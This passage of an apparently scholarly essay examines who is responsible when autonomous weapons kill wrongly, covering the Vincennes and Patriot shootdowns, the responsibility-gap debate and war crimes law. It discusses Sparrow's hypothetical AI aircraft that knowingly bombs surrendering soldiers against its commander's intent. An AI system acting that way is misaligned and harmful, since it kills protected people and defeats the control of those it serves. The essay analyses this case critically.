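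Rogers clearly had control, since he held his fire at 37 kilometres, and his advisers could have obtained accurate information. A commander in that position can be responsible for a mistake, and so can an adviser who does not check. But each man relied on the one below him, and the inquiry accepted this as reasonable in combat. That is partly fair to Rogers, who was also dealing with gunboats and could not check every report, but it is much less fair as a general rule because it lets a false report pass up the chain of command without anyone having to answer for it.

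The Patriot crew had control too, but much less chance to discover that the computer was wrong. Their position was close to that of the hypothetical officer whose screen showed only a label and a countdown. Their trust in the computer resembles automation bias, but their instructors had taught them to trust it and they had very little other evidence. They could have waited, but they would have risked their own lives if the missile had been real. Most of the blame belongs to the people who approved the broad criteria and those who sent the battery to war without its communications equipment. The published findings do not identify them.

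Having a human in the loop did not ensure responsibility in either case. After the *Vincennes* shootdown, Crist identified an officer who had failed to check, but Carlucci had even a private censure withdrawn. In Kuwait the crew formally decided to fire, but other people had determined nearly everything the crew could know about that decision.

The proposed remedies were more specific than a demand for human approval. Crowe and Fogarty wanted the large screens to show altitude, and the Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more control and better links to other radars. Such changes give officers a better chance to notice an error and make it fairer to blame them for ignoring one, but they do not remove the pressure of combat. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, shot down an American F/A-18 during operations against the Houthis in Yemen. The War Zone's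 *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* again attributes the mistake to many problems, some systemic.

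## 2004 to 2022: the argument that no one is responsible for an autonomous weapon, and its critics

Inquiries into the 1988 and 2003 shootdowns found human mistakes, though hardly anyone faced consequences for them. From 2004, some philosophers argued that a future weapon could kill the wrong people even when everyone involved had done their job properly, leaving nobody to blame. Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapons systems), credits Andreas Matthias with the term "responsibility gap" and Robert Sparrow with applying it to weapons.

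### Matthias and machines that learn

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias, who worked at the University of Kassel's computing centre, began with how people normally divide responsibility for a machine between its maker and its user. The maker describes in a manual what the machine will do. Someone who follows the manual can predict the machine's behaviour, and so takes over control and responsibility. If the machine does something else, the maker is responsible. By the same rule, a man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is.

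Matthias describes an accident for which nobody is to blame. A technician on Earth is steering a vehicle across Mars by radio. Signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Society absorbs the loss. Matthias then imagines that the vehicle has a program that learns to choose the route, using film of the terrain and records of how hard each stretch was to cross. If this vehicle falls into a hole, the technician did not steer it there. The programmer can say that his method was sound and that the vehicle relied on data it collected on Mars, long after he finished work.

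Matthias also gives everyday examples. An elevator system that adapts to passenger traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. A robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a child. A program that diagnoses lung cancer, for clinics with no pathologist, tells a healthy patient that he is ill. The cancer program is a poor example of lost control, because its designers deliberately made it more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a tumour. They may deserve no blame for that choice, but they made it and can explain it.

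How much control a designer loses depends on how the machine learns.

| Kind of system | How it learns | What its designer can still check |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic system | Adds facts and rules to a store of explicit statements | Every rule, which a person can read and correct |
| Neural network | Adjusts numerical weights on the connections between simple units until its outputs match a set of examples | Its behaviour, by trying test inputs |
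| Reinforcement learning | Tries out actions during use and adjusts itself according to the results | Its behaviour so far, since it keeps changing |
| Genetic algorithm | Varies and recombines possible solutions and keeps the most successful | The building blocks of a solution and what they mean |
| Genetic programming | Evolves a whole program in the same way | Very little, because a machine wrote the code |

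Matthias adds autonomous agents, which act where their designer cannot see them. His examples include the targeting systems of military missiles.

His best argument is about reinforcement learning. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so its designer must allow them. But a machine need not keep learning after it enters service. An army could train a weapon on a firing range, fix its weights and test it before sending it to war. The weapon would still be opaque, like any neural network, but its error rate in given conditions would stay the same. Officials who let a weapon keep learning from live targets have chosen to let it make mistakes on people.

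In a footnote, Matthias anticipates and dismisses the reply that makers can at least know how often a machine goes wrong. Even if 97 per cent of elevators run within 1 per cent of their best performance, he says, this guarantees nothing about any particular elevator, and so does not help to decide who is responsible. Much of the later debate is about whether he was right to dismiss statistics so quickly.

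He also thought that society could not realistically give up learning machines, so the gap would remain. This is plausible for medicine and traffic control but less so for weapons, because many states have given up anti-personnel mines. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use weapons that create such a gap.

### The attack on surrendering soldiers

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007), a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, imagines an aircraft directed by an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The machine has not malfunctioned or misread its orders. It has reasons, though bad ones. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or it wants to frighten onlookers or avenge other robots. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge,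 and Sparrow asks whom we should try when a machine does it.

His argument runs as follows:

1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if, typically, nobody can justly hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible for the attack unless they were negligent, because they could neither predict nor control the machine's choice.
3. The commander is not responsible, because her orders did not determine the machine's choice.
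4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. Nobody else is responsible.
6. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon in war.

Sparrow does not state the fifth premise, but he needs it.

The requirement that someone be responsible applies to any weapon, and Sparrow uses it against landmines too. The fourth premise, that the machine cannot be punished, is also true of ordinary weapons such as rifles. The argument fails for a rifle because the person who fired it is responsible. The case against autonomous weapons therefore rests mainly on the premises about programmers and commanders, and both depend on how the machine operates.

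They also depend on what "autonomous" means. Sparrow has in mind a machine more like a person, which acts on internal states that function as desires, beliefs and values, and revises them as it gains experience. A weapon that only selects and attacks targets without an operator does not meet his definition. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were morally comparable to long-range artillery.

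Sparrow also accepted that human approval of each attack would avoid the problem for a while. The manager of an American programme for robotic ground forces had assured him by email in 2002 that a person would always have to approve the use of lethal force. Sparrow doubted that this would last, since an enemy can jam radio links and air combat may become too fast for people. He added that approval does not help much if a pilot fires because software has marked an object as hostile. The Patriot crew in 2003 had been in nearly that position.

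### The programmers and the officials who accept a risk

Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing programmers. First, they may have warned the buyer that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the buyer takes on the responsibility. Second, a machine that learns may act on its experience more than on its original program. Blaming the programmers would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

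The comparison with parents is not very convincing. Designers, unlike parents, specify the goals of what they create, test it and sell it for a purpose. In another footnote, Sparrow says that the machine's "reasons" might just be the result of a calculation that weighs goals such as preserving friendly forces and damaging enemy morale. If so, the surrender case is close to Wiener's war game, and the machine bombed the column because somebody gave prisoners' lives too little weight or left them out of the calculation. Soldiers surrender in most wars, so the designers could have planned for it without foreseeing this particular column.

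In *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) offer a more general reply based on engineering. Nobody can build a bridge that will never collapse, so someone must decide how reliable it has to be, given its cost and the consequences of a collapse. They call this required reliability the tolerance level. It might require the bridge to last 100 years, at temperatures from −20 to 50 degrees, under vehicles of up to five tons. If the bridge collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector too. If it collapses because someone drives a seven-ton truck across it, the driver is to blame.

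The same scheme would apply to an autonomous weapon. Public authorities would have to set the reliability that morality requires and test whether the weapon achieves it. Engineers would have to build it to that standard, and commanders would have to use it only in the conditions officials had approved. Any of them who failed in these duties could be to blame for a resulting death. They could be to blame even if they had not predicted the particular attack, so the weapon's ability to learn does not excuse them. The scheme also casts doubt on Sparrow's unstated premise, because he never considered the officials who license a weapon.

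It does not remove every responsibility gap, however. Simpson and Müller accept that if the permitted error is one civilian death for every 100 combatants killed, nobody is to blame for civilian deaths within that limit, just as nobody is to blame when rain expected once in 300 years washes away a well-built bridge. Someone may still owe compensation, as a company that was right to sell a malaria drug may owe it to the few patients who suffer hallucinations.

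Investigators usually cannot tell from one death whether a weapon has met such a standard. Suppose it has attacked 300 combatants and nine civilians. At the permitted rate, they would expect it to have attacked three civilians, and nine or more would occur by chance only about four times in 1,000. They would then have good reason to suspect the weapon or the way commanders used it. This kind of responsibility therefore works only if somebody records every attack, including the ones that went well.

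### The commander

When a shell lands in the wrong place, we hold the officer who ordered the shot responsible, because she accepted the risk. Sparrow grants that the same reasoning would cover an autonomous weapon that was merely unpredictable, but he thinks it fails once the weapon really chooses its targets. Those choices are not random like the scatter of shells, and the officer's orders influence them but do not determine them. Beyond some degree of autonomy, he argues, it would be unfair to hold her responsible.

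Sparrow compares the machine to a child soldier. Children can plan and act, and a commander does not fully control them, but they do not understand the morality of their actions well enough to deserve punishment. He thinks that when they kill civilians, nobody is responsible for the deaths. Similarly, machines may become independent enough that the commander is no longer responsible for what they do, long before they can be responsible themselves.

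Simpson and Müller think the comparison supports the opposite conclusion. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries, and Kony and his adult lieutenants are undoubtedly responsible for the killings that followed. It is negligent to give a dangerous tool to someone who is not competent to use it. They do think children can create a responsibility gap in other circumstances. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in England murdered a toddler, James Bulger. Unlike Kony's child soldiers, they had not been armed and sent out to kill, so if their parents could not have foreseen the murder, nobody was fully responsible for it.

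This is a good answer to what Sparrow says about child soldiers, but it proves less about machines. Kony wanted unjust killings, whereas a commander who receives a weapon that has passed its tests is more like a mother who lends her car to a son with a driving licence. If the son deliberately runs someone over, we blame him and not her. If a machine did the equivalent, we could not blame the machine as we blame the son, so some of Sparrow's problem remains.

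Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that the commander has more control than Sparrow and Matthias allow. On his account, she controls an outcome if she can give some order and, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave that order and would not occur if she did not. She controls whether people face the risk of being bombed, but not whether the weapon bombs a particular group of soldiers, because it might well not bomb them after the same order.

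For example, suppose that a weapon wrongly attacks one civilian vehicle in 1,000. If a commander sends it to a road that 500 civilian vehicles will use, the chance that it attacks at least one is about 39 per cent. If she sends it to a desert track that ten will use, the chance is about 1 per cent. If she keeps it on the ground, none of these drivers is in danger from it. Matthias was right that a rate does not predict a single case, but she can decide how many drivers to endanger without knowing which of them might die.

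Himmelreich claims only that this control partly explains why the commander is responsible. Being responsible may mean that she has to explain herself and perhaps apologise, but not necessarily that she deserves blame. He also limits the claim to commanders who have a real choice about deploying the weapon, which excludes a lieutenant ordered to switch it on.

His argument works best for a weapon whose error rate somebody has measured in similar conditions. Parnas's doubts about testing missile defence apply here, since a rate measured on a quiet test range may be badly wrong in a crowded city. If the weapon keeps learning, even a good measurement will go out of date. The commander may still be responsible, because she would be reckless to send out a weapon if she knew that nobody could estimate its errors. The philosopher Seumas Miller argues that even an unpredictable, self-learning weapon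 may be acceptable under some restricted conditions. For instance, a commander who keeps such a weapon over open sea limits the harm it can do, even if she cannot predict how it will behave.

Himmelreich also changes the surrender case. His drone mistakes the soldiers for legitimate targets, while Sparrow's machine knows that they are surrendering and kills them anyway. A commander accepts the risk of mistakes when she uses any weapon. Deliberate disobedience is harder to treat as a risk she accepts, because we do not normally hold an officer responsible for everything a rebellious soldier does. Sparrow's argument is therefore strongest when applied to a machine with purposes of its own, which nobody has built, and much weaker when applied to a weapon that classifies images badly.

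### The machine

Sparrow seriously considers whether the machine itself could be put on trial. A court could dock its wages, if it earned any, and the authorities could lock it up, give it electric shocks or destroy it. But he thinks none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that could move us to pity. Hearing that it had friction in its gears would not comfort a victim's family. We would also have to feel that we had seriously wronged the machine if it later turned out to be innocent.

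If a machine could suffer like this, it could be responsible, but we would then have to care about its death as much as a soldier's. Armies want robots largely so that they can fight without risking such deaths. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever meet the conditions for responsibility, though he names the philosopher Daniel Dennett as a serious defender of the view that one could. The premise that machines cannot be responsible does not depend on whether they learn, because a machine might learn constantly and make brilliant tactical decisions without feeling anything.

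Michael Robillard rejects both sides of this debate. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), he calls it incoherent to suppose that a weapon makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. In a shorter version for an Oxford ethics blog, *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, he says we have to choose whether to regard the weapon as a moral agent. If it is one, it is responsible in proportion to its autonomy, and it may have rights that we violate by reprogramming it or sending it to war. If it is not, it only carries out procedures that people have decided on, and running a procedure as software is morally no different from having an office full of clerks carry it out.

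Robillard favours the view that responsibility falls on the people who contributed to the harm, depending on their knowledge and control. If none of them could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident and nobody is to blame, as with any unforeseeable equipment failure, whether or not the weapon is autonomous.

Sparrow's example of children is a problem for the claim that a weapon must be either a tool or a moral agent, because a ten-year-old makes decisions without being fully responsible for them. Robillard could reply that responsibility comes in degrees. But the machine's small share and its commander's might still add up to less than a human killer would have borne. Sparrow put his point more cautiously in 2016. In a passage that Himmelreich quotes, he suggested that a machine might have just enough agency to interfere with the "transmission" of its operator's intention.

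Robillard's position is more persuasive for the weapons that armies have now. A drone that compares camera images with stored examples has no aims that could compete with its commander's. But his comparison with an office is awkward for his argument, because Thompson found the problem of many hands in offices. A reader of the blog post similarly objected that even if somebody is always responsible in principle, there may be so many people between the first line of code and the explosion that nobody can work out who. Oimann thinks that philosophers disagree about responsibility gaps partly because they confuse them with the problem of many hands.

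Robillard also worries that talk of a gap is dangerous, because designers and officers who believe in it have less reason to ask whether they were at fault. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) calls this the most pressing ethical risk, arguing that commanders will use machines as an excuse to give up their own judgement. Wiener had suspected the same motive in 1964. That motive is a good reason to examine claims of a gap sceptically, but it does not show that they are false.

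### What would be bad about a gap

Sparrow defends his demand for a responsible person mainly as a matter of respect. If nobody answers for killing our enemies, he writes, we treat them like vermin. He thinks the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why the killing happened. He also argues that the rules of war will deter nobody unless courts have someone to prosecute. He accepts that sometimes nobody is responsible for an accident, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

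Simpson and Müller think the more important question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly. In an example they adapt from the philosopher James Lenman, 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death.

| Policy | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 20 |
| Cut the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, but raise it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
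| Remove the risk for half the people and halve it for the rest | 10 |
| Cut everyone's risk to a quarter | 10 |

The third policy saves more lives than the second but looks unjust, because a million people face five times their original risk for the sake of everyone else. Autonomous weapons could be criticised on the same grounds, since they protect one side's soldiers but expose the other side's civilians to a new danger. Simpson and Müller reply that this danger should be compared with the danger those civilians would face from human troops. If machines are safer for them, the weapons resemble the fourth policy, which benefits everyone but some more than others. Reducing everyone's risk equally would be fairer, but Simpson and Müller do not think the technology can do that.

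They therefore argue that the weapon must endanger civilians less than an all-human force would, and as little as is technically feasible. They expect some weapons to meet both conditions, particularly underwater, in space or against armoured vehicles, which have distinctive shapes, and they favour regulation over a ban.

Whether autonomous weapons would reduce civilian deaths overall depends a good deal on whether they would make wars more frequent. If they halved civilian deaths in each war but made wars three times as frequent, total civilian deaths would rise by half. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that leaders might go to war more readily with such weapons, but do not resolve the problem. Their argument therefore defends using the weapons in a given war much more completely than it defends owning them.

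Simpson and Müller also discuss the complaint that killing with robots is disrespectful. They expect people to get used to robots in war, as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines they once disliked. Nobody now considers it disrespectful to kill with artillery. This may be right about how people will feel, but it does not address what Sparrow says relatives are owed, because a family that is used to robots may still want someone to explain why one killed their son.

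Peter Königs agrees that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but argues that these need not be a problem, according to an abstract in the Oxford University Research Archive's entry for *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). Defining a "gap" as the absence of something that ought to be there would not refute him, because it settles only how to use the word. Himmelreich, who has a similar doubt, describes a gap as a case in which something acts without being a moral agent and nobody is responsible for what it does, though a person who did the same would be. He points out that this also covers harm by animals, and few people think that a fatal dog bite raises a deep problem about responsibility if the owner had taken every care.

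Whether a responsibility gap is bad depends partly on how it came about. Oimann separates easy cases, in which someone deliberately uses a weapon to commit a crime, from hard ones, in which nobody acted intentionally or carelessly. Many hard cases will look like ordinary accidents. But an army that buys a weapon knowing that it will sometimes kill the wrong people has chosen to accept those deaths. The victims' relatives may not be entitled to see someone punished, but they can reasonably expect an official to tell them what error rate the army accepted, who approved it and why, even if the answer gives them little comfort.

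## 2013 to 2026: proposals to fill the gap or to accept it

Sparrow wanted armies to give up weapons that leave nobody to blame. Other philosophers accept that ordinary blame may fail but look for a substitute. A senior officer could agree in advance to take the blame, the designers could make amends without being at fault, or the whole group could answer for a death. The philosopher John Danaher thinks people should sometimes leave the gap open.

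### Four kinds of gap

These proposals are hard to compare because they fill different gaps. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four. In the invented case below, an autonomous drone destroys an ambulance.

| Gap | What is missing | The ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone has a good excuse, because nobody could have predicted the mistake |
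| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own conduct to others | The officer who launched the drone cannot tell the driver's widow why it attacked |
| Public accountability | Officials who can justify their conduct to a body that may impose consequences | The ministry cannot answer parliament, because a contractor keeps the software secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to do it | The engineers thought civilian safety was the army's concern, and the crew had no training in resisting pressure from superiors |

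A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. If the state compensates the widow without having to prove fault, she has money but no explanation. A contractor that can easily afford the payments has little reason to change, and compensation does not address reckless work that has not yet hurt anyone. Software that people can inspect also helps less than it seems to. Suppose engineers discover after six months that dust on the ambulance's red cross misled the drone. The officer can now explain the attack, but she still could not have foreseen it. She could also be culpable without any explanation of the software if she knew nobody could predict what the drone would do and sent it over a town anyway.

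Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also criticise Simpson and Müller's proposal that a weapon should be as safe as is technically feasible. They fear engineers would end up setting the standard they are judged by. Engineers may honestly believe they did everything that could reasonably be expected of them, while a well-informed public disagrees. Courts have faced the same problem in medical negligence cases, and have tended to stop relying only on what other doctors consider reasonable.

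Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, object that such distinctions may only confuse matters, because people mainly want to know whom to blame. That is often true, but the father of the Navy pilot killed by a Patriot missile in 2003 did not want anyone punished. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the present concept defective and instead divides it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Separating knowledge from control is useful in practice, because better records may help an inquiry find out who was responsible but do not give control of a weapon to the people who ought to have it.

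### A blank cheque

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2013), Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war, and that neither the programmers nor the machine can be. They propose that a president or general should accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever autonomous weapons do, as a condition of holding the office and in return for its prestige and power. That person would also receive the praise if the machines behaved well.

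Champagne and Tonkens compare her to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for her officers' conduct as part of the job, even if nobody can trace it to anything she did. In their view, this is not scapegoating because she gives informed consent. If someone forced her to sign, that person would be responsible instead. Lower-ranking soldiers could also record whether they were willing to share the responsibility. If nobody would sign, the army should not use the weapons. Champagne and Tonkens suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign, since the answers might be enough to stop development.

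An official who expects to be punished has a strong reason to demand better testing. But Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke call the proposal a form of scapegoating, because it holds people accountable for things they are not responsible for. Consent does not obviously solve this problem. A mother who offers to serve her son's prison sentence may be well informed and willing, but she still does not deserve prison. Champagne and Tonkens answer that blame does not always require a causal link to the act. They also say that only people who deserve punishment should receive it, so they need to show that signing makes the official deserve it.

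Her signature does not change whether she deserves blame. She does if she is reckless in releasing a weapon, but she has done nothing wrong if the weapon has passed realistic tests and she has good reason to think it will save lives. The signature is useful mainly as evidence, because it stops her from saying later that she did not know the risks or that somebody else decided. It also gives the public a name, which the published findings on the Patriot shootdowns did not. But it could do harm if, like the leaders' announcements that Thompson criticised, it ended the search for others who were at fault.

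Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke would hold the user responsible without a special contract. They argue that society gives people the freedom to act only if others can hold them to account for violating rights. A machine cannot be held to account in this way, so its user in effect lends it her own freedom and answers for how it uses that freedom. This argument works fairly well for the owner of a driverless car. In an army, it is less clear whether the user is the lieutenant who switches on the weapon or the government whose war he is fighting.

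They reject a similar proposal by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, who would hold responsible anyone who knowingly gambles on a weapon. Their counterexample is a careful traveller who knows that she might be mugged on holiday but is not responsible if it happens. The comparison is weak because a commander who gambles on a weapon risks other people's lives, while the traveller risks only her own safety and has a mugger to blame.

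### Making amends without being at fault

*Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) discusses an incident in Afghanistan, where Paul Scharre, then an American soldier, was leading a sniper team. The Taliban sent out a small girl as a scout, and the team watched her report its position by radio. Scharre says nobody suggested shooting her, though he believes the law would have allowed it. Goetze imagines armed drones in the team's place killing her, or killing an innocent girl who was talking to a friend on a walkie-talkie. He accepts that perhaps nobody would be to blame for either death, but argues that the people who built and used the drones must still take responsibility.

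Goetze compares weapon designers to parents. If a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner, we expect the parents to apologise and help clean up. We would think badly of them if they merely scolded the child, as a stranger might. Goetze calls the parents' position "moral entanglement", which arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another's behaviour begins. He argues that designers are similarly entangled with a weapon because they chose its training data, set the goals it learned to pursue and decided when its training was complete.

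Designers who take responsibility would apologise, explain what happened, and change the weapon and how they develop it. They might also give up their military contracts. Officers and politicians would owe the victims something similar, such as compensation. Goetze prefers this to imposing strict liability or a professional code, because he wants an explanation of why these particular people owe anything. Computing associations can expel members, but unlike a doctor who loses her licence, an expelled programmer can keep working.

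Goetze's proposal would improve explanations and encourage designers to prevent future deaths, but it leaves the culpability gap open by design. An organisation could exploit this by making amends without accepting blame for something that was its fault. The United States admitted no fault in its settlement over Flight 655. The settlement was better than paying nothing, but it did not establish who should have acted differently.

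Goetze's measure of the obligation is also a problem. He thinks the obligation is stronger when the connection to the harm is more central to a person's identity, which is why parents usually owe more than citizens do. By this measure, a programmer who cares deeply about her work owes more than a colleague who wrote the same code and never thinks about it. It seems better to judge them by what they did and what they could have learned about its dangers. Some programmers would also never hear of the deaths, because armies keep many attacks secret.

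### Everyone in the chain

Seumas Miller holds the members of a group jointly responsible without treating the group as a person. In one of Miller's (2025) examples, a soldier sees a man digging and suspects that he is burying a bomb. A drone films the man from several angles, analysts correctly conclude that he is a terrorist laying a bomb, their commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Each does one part of the job, believing that together they will achieve their shared aim of killing the man only if he is laying a bomb. They are therefore jointly responsible for killing him, though the army's rules may make only the commander answerable for it.

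Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke raise two objections to sharing responsibility in this way. It may be unfair to a member who intended no harm and was not careless, and if everyone is responsible, perhaps nobody is accountable. Miller partly answers the second objection. In his view, each member is responsible for the whole outcome, together with the others, so adding a tenth person does not reduce the responsibility of the other nine. But he would vary punishment according to what each person contributed, so someone who contributed very little might face almost none.

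Unfairness is a greater problem, and Miller's example avoids it because the analysts were right. Suppose instead that the man was a farmer digging a ditch. Killing him would have been contrary to the group's shared aim. The group would still have carried out the attack together, but to blame them fairly for the mistake, we would need to know which individuals should have recognised the ditch and which had reason to doubt the analysts.

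Miller's account better explains what happens when software replaces the analysts. He argues that a machine cannot share the group's aim. It identifies a target whether or not anybody will fire, and does not care whether the man is innocent. The army has then removed people whose duty was to judge, and nobody has that duty unless the army reassigns it. Miller would require an analyst to check the software's suggestion against further images and give the commander an independent opinion. Redesigning a job this way can create a responsibility that did not exist before.

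This is impossible if the weapon must fire before anyone can make a reliable judgement. Miller thinks it might sometimes be right to use such a weapon even with civilians nearby, and holds the commanders who decided to deploy it jointly responsible for the results. He therefore denies that unpredictable weapons create a moral gap, though he allows that there may be a legal one (Miller 2025, *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, a policy note).

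### The organisation as an agent

Christian List, a philosopher who studies collective decisions, argues instead that some groups are agents in their own right and can hold judgements that their members do not. In a hypothetical example, a board of three officials approves a weapon if, for each of three conditions, a majority agrees that the weapon meets it.

| | Accurate enough? | Can crews stop it in time? | Were the tests realistic? | Own view of the weapon |
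|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | Yes | Yes | No | Reject |
| Official B | Yes | No | Yes | Reject |
| Official C | No | Yes | Yes | Reject |
| Board | Yes | Yes | Yes | Approve |

All three officials think the weapon is unfit, but the board approves it. If it later kills civilians, each can truthfully say they were against it. Treating the board as an agent lets people blame it for a decision that was not any member's own. But the officials could have objected when they saw the result, and Thompson would want whoever chose the voting rule to answer for it.

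Blaming an organisation is also difficult because it cannot feel anything. Champagne and Tonkens point out that fining a company works only because it costs people money. When a court fines an army, the taxpayers pay, and many of them may have opposed the war. Writing after the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster, Coeckelbergh (2010) argues more broadly in *Moral Responsibility, Technology, and Experiences of the Tragic* that it is inappropriate to place full moral responsibility on individuals, or on groups treated as individuals, when many people contributed and none had full knowledge or control. Still, there are good reasons to make an organisation liable whether or not it deserves blame, because it can pay compensation and change its procedures.

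List thinks that machines, like companies, might qualify as responsible agents under certain conditions. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke reply that nothing suggests present or foreseeable computers could be genuine moral agents. Companies, unlike computers, are made up of people who can understand criticism and act on it.

### Danaher and the relief of not choosing

In 2016 Danaher described a mismatch between people's desire to punish someone for a harm and the absence of anyone who deserves it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci share his worry that this may lead people to look for a scapegoat. If a drone kills the guests at a wedding, for instance, people may blame the operator because she is the easiest person to find, even if she had no chance to stop the strike. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, see this as part of an old dispute about how much importance to give to "reactive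 attitudes" such as resentment. The anger of the bereaved is a good reason to investigate and explain the deaths, but it does not make an innocent operator guilty.

Danaher (2022) also argues, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome. People face tragic choices, in which every option sacrifices something important. They may persuade themselves that the choice was not tragic, pass it to somebody else, or make it and live with the psychological consequences. Each approach does some harm, and Danaher thinks that passing the choice to a machine does less harm than passing it to another person. People gain this benefit only if they accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for the result.

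Suppose a battery has one interceptor left and two rockets are approaching, one heading for a village of 40 people and the other for a hospital with 25 patients. An officer who has to choose which rocket to intercept may feel guilty for the rest of her life, although either choice would have been defensible. If software chooses instead, neither she nor any other officer has to bear that guilt. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, notes that Danaher is more concerned with moral responsibility than with legal liability, so the state could still compensate the families.

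This argument is humane and seems right for the officer at the battery, but it does not apply to most of the killings that worry critics of autonomous weapons. Shooting down an airliner by mistake is terrible, but the officer faced no conflict of values, because she would not have fired if she had known it was an airliner. In many attacks, the commander could also have waited or called the attack off.

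Even at the battery, the software does not remove the choice, because an official decided beforehand whether it should count people equally or give patients priority, just as somebody set the value of a city in Wiener's war game. That official had time to think and could have asked for advice, so she has less claim to relief from guilt. The benefits may also go to the wrong people. An army defending its own citizens can ask them whether they accept the rule, but in an attack the army spares its own officers the guilt while the people killed are foreign civilians who were never asked.

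*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* draws on the philosopher Michael Walzer to argue that people who use violence to prevent a greater evil remain responsible for the wrong they do, and that nobody should dilute that burden or shift it to a machine. But the paper adds that a commander may also do wrong by refusing a machine that would have saved civilians. If so, the decision to use a machine can itself be tragic, and the commander cannot avoid it by delegating it to the machine.

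In war, Danaher's second claim is therefore mainly a reason not to blame operators for dilemmas that others left to a machine. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* proposes an arrangement that would put more of the responsibility on commanders. They would choose which certified system to use and, according to the risk, set where and when it could act with a given degree of autonomy. A commander who marked a wood at dawn as free of civilians would be responsible for how carefully she had checked and how long she let the permission last, even if she never saw the people the drones attacked there that afternoon.

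## 1998 to 2026: war crimes law, state responsibility and compensation

A commander who carelessly marks a wood as free of civilians may deserve blame, but a court can convict her only if the law makes her carelessness a crime. The main modern statement of war crimes law is the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, and it applies to individuals. Other rules require states to repair the damage when they break the law of war, and national courts sometimes allow victims to sue. Lawyers disagree about whether these rules make anyone responsible for an unlawful attack by an autonomous weapon.

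### One attack in three versions

Sparrow's 2007 example of a machine that attacks surrendering soldiers is a good test because the law on such killings is clear. In a war between states, Article 8 of the Rome Statute makes it a war crime to kill or wound a combatant who has laid down his arms and surrendered.

Suppose that a captain sends an autonomous drone to attack a trench. Twelve enemy soldiers there have put down their rifles and raised their hands, and the drone kills them. Her colonel had approved such drones for the whole campaign. What the law can do depends on why it happened:

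- Deliberate order: the captain knew that the soldiers had surrendered and sent the drone to kill them.
- Known error rate: tests had found that the drone fails to recognise 2 per cent of surrenders, and both officers had read the results.
- Unforeseeable failure: the drone had passed realistic tests, but the soldiers were wearing foil blankets against the cold, and the reflections made it classify their raised arms as rocket launchers. Nobody had reason to test for this.

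| Route | What someone must prove | Deliberate order | Known error rate | Unforeseeable failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct criminal liability | Intent and knowledge; for some courts, recklessness | Captain | Doubtful in The Hague, possible where recklessness suffices | Nobody |
| Command responsibility | A subordinate's crime that the commander knew or should have known about and did not prevent or punish | Colonel, if he knew or should have known | Nobody, unless a human subordinate committed a crime | Nobody |
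| Duty of precaution | That a planner omitted a feasible safeguard | Captain | Either officer, if a safeguard was feasible | Probably nobody |
| State responsibility | A breach of international law by the state | State | State | State, if the attack still counts as a breach |
| Civil claim in an American court | Negligence or a defective product, and an exception to immunity | Very unlikely to succeed | Very unlikely to succeed | Very unlikely to succeed |

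Only the unforeseeable failure leaves the state as the sole party that could be liable, and even the state might have a defence.

### The captain

Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers people who commit a crime, order it or knowingly help with it. If the captain wanted the soldiers dead, she is responsible and the drone was her weapon. Lawyers who think an autonomous machine is more like a soldier reach the same result. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, explains an old doctrine that the legal scholar Neha Jain has applied to robots. In his example, a woman mixes poison with sugar and asks her ten-year-old son to put some in his father's tea. The boy is innocent, and the law treats his mother as the killer.

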